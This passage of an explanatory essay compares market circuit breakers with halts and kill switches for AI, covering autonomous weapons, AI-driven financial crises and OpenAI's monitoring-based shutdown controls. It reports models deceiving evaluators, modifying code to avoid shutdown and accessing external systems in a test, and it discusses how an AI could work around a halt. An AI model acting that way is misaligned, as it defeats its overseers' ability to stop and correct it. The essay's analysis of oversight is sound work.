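The trigger for an automatic halt must also be set in advance. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this lesson from CME's five-second pause, which could act in time because its designers had foreseen trouble too fast for people to handle. He expected safety measures for machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, to need the same preparation. But he cautioned that the programs in the Flash Crash were not especially intelligent and posed a fundamentally different kind of threat. The lesson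 about preparing for fast events applies to AI more easily than CME's method does, since CME's designers knew which chain of orders to look for.

Exchanges could limit the damage afterwards by cancelling many of the worst trades, although some people lost money for good. A market can therefore survive a halt that comes several minutes late, which may not be true of a system that controls weapons or a power grid.

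The fourth feature may matter most for advanced AI. An exchange stops a program by refusing to match its orders, whatever the program's code. Traders do adapt to halts, for example by selling before a threshold, but none of the programs in these crashes is known to have tried to disable one. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) reports that AI models in research settings have deceived evaluators and modified code to avoid shutdown. The institute's researchers think human oversight of AI is already gradually eroding. If a system can anticipate a halt and work around it, past success in stopping ordinary trading programs gives little reason to expect that a halt would stop that system.

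### Could a war have a circuit breaker?

The defence analyst Paul Scharre uses the Flash Crash to ask whether autonomous weapons could start a "flash war", in which two sides' machines escalate a conflict before people can intervene. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who worries less about a single weapon than about linked systems. If rival countries' machines patrol the same border, and each is allowed to fire in self-defence and call in others, a small clash could spread quickly.

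A stock exchange can halt trading for both buyers and sellers, but no comparable authority can stop both armies in a war. Bradford Tousley, then a director at the US military research agency DARPA, told Scharre that circuit breakers were useful for controlling damage in markets but that "there's no 'time out' in the military". In an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said he still saw no good way to stop a war fought at machine speed.

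Tousley nevertheless thought a flash war unlikely in the physical world. Even a hypersonic missile might take 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, which leaves people some time to think. The exceptions were cyberspace and electronic warfare, where harm can happen in milliseconds. The comparison with trading therefore fits automated cyberattacks better than it fits ships and aircraft.

The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is more hopeful. It has published a proposal for automatic limits on military AI that would take effect when fighting passed a pre-set intensity, to give commanders time to assess the situation. A country could adopt this for its own forces without a treaty or a body like an exchange to impose it. But an army that slows its weapons while the enemy's keep firing may lose, so each side has a reason to set the threshold high or switch the limit off.

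Scharre's account of Knight Capital also makes the problem look more technical than it was. *Army of None* says there was no way to stop the program because its developers had not installed a kill switch. The SEC found that Knight's staff did eventually stop the router, but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. An army could likewise give its officers a working off switch and still leave them unsure when to use it.

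### Crises that a trading halt cannot reach

Economists who study AI in finance mostly worry about financial crises, not runaway trading programs. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to model how AI affects financial stability. They find that AI amplifies three existing weaknesses: heavy borrowing, shortages of cash in a crisis, and positions that outsiders can't see. AI systems process information quickly and often learn from the same data, and each firm has more reason to pull out when it expects the others to. Crises therefore unfold faster and are more severe.

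*AI financial crises*, a summary of a VoxEU column, reports that financial stress that once took days or weeks to build can now build in minutes or hours. According to the column, AI may also steady the system, depending on the objectives people give it and how severe the shock is.

A trading halt does little about these weaknesses. If a bank's lenders all want their money back, stopping trade in its shares doesn't give it any cash. Danielsson's (2026) lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, list a runaway algorithm or a trading outage among the consequences that do not threaten the whole financial system. By that standard, the circuit breakers succeeded at the easier problem.

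Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to develop their own AI systems and expertise. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* adds that these systems should communicate directly with those of financial firms, and that emergency lending should start automatically. Like a trading halt, such lending would follow a rule that people set in advance and a machine carries out, but it would supply money instead of stopping trades. It would also commit public funds before any official had judged whether the firms deserved rescue.

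The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* advised regulators and trading venues to consider whether AI-driven trading called for new or revised circuit breakers. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The programs that did the damage on May 6, 2010, had no such strategy. A halt could still stop the trades of a model that did, but the model might also learn to profit from the halt, for example by selling just before a threshold is reached.

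### Stopping an AI model

AI companies have begun to build halts for their own systems, again partly in response to visible incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause has the same weakness as the trading halts as evidence about gradual loss of control, because we would expect a company to react to such an incident under either hypothesis.

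OpenAI described its newer controls in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The automatic stop is set in advance, like a trading pause, while a halt that staff order on their own judgement is closer to an override.

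If a halt had stopped Knight's router after 35 seconds, the firm would have built up about $86 million of unwanted positions at the router's average pace and lost roughly $6 million instead of $460 million. But those 35 seconds start only when someone orders the halt. At Citigroup, the trader took 11 minutes to notice the mistake and three to cancel the orders, so halting them in 35 seconds would have saved less than two and a half of the 14 minutes.

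OpenAI has a partial answer to slow human reactions. If staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes, the company halts the process that caused it, according to eWeek. By contrast, a stock normally reopens after a US trading pause. Stopping by default suits a training run, which can usually wait, better than a stock market, where a long closure can trap people who need to sell. OpenAI's rule still depends on monitoring to raise the alert.

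OpenAI's halt also covers only OpenAI's jobs, much as a trading firm's kill function covers only its own orders. US lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an August article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. A law could require every large AI developer to maintain a halt mechanism, as US rules require every stock venue to observe a trading pause. Such a law would be much harder to enforce on copies of a model that other people run on their own computers.
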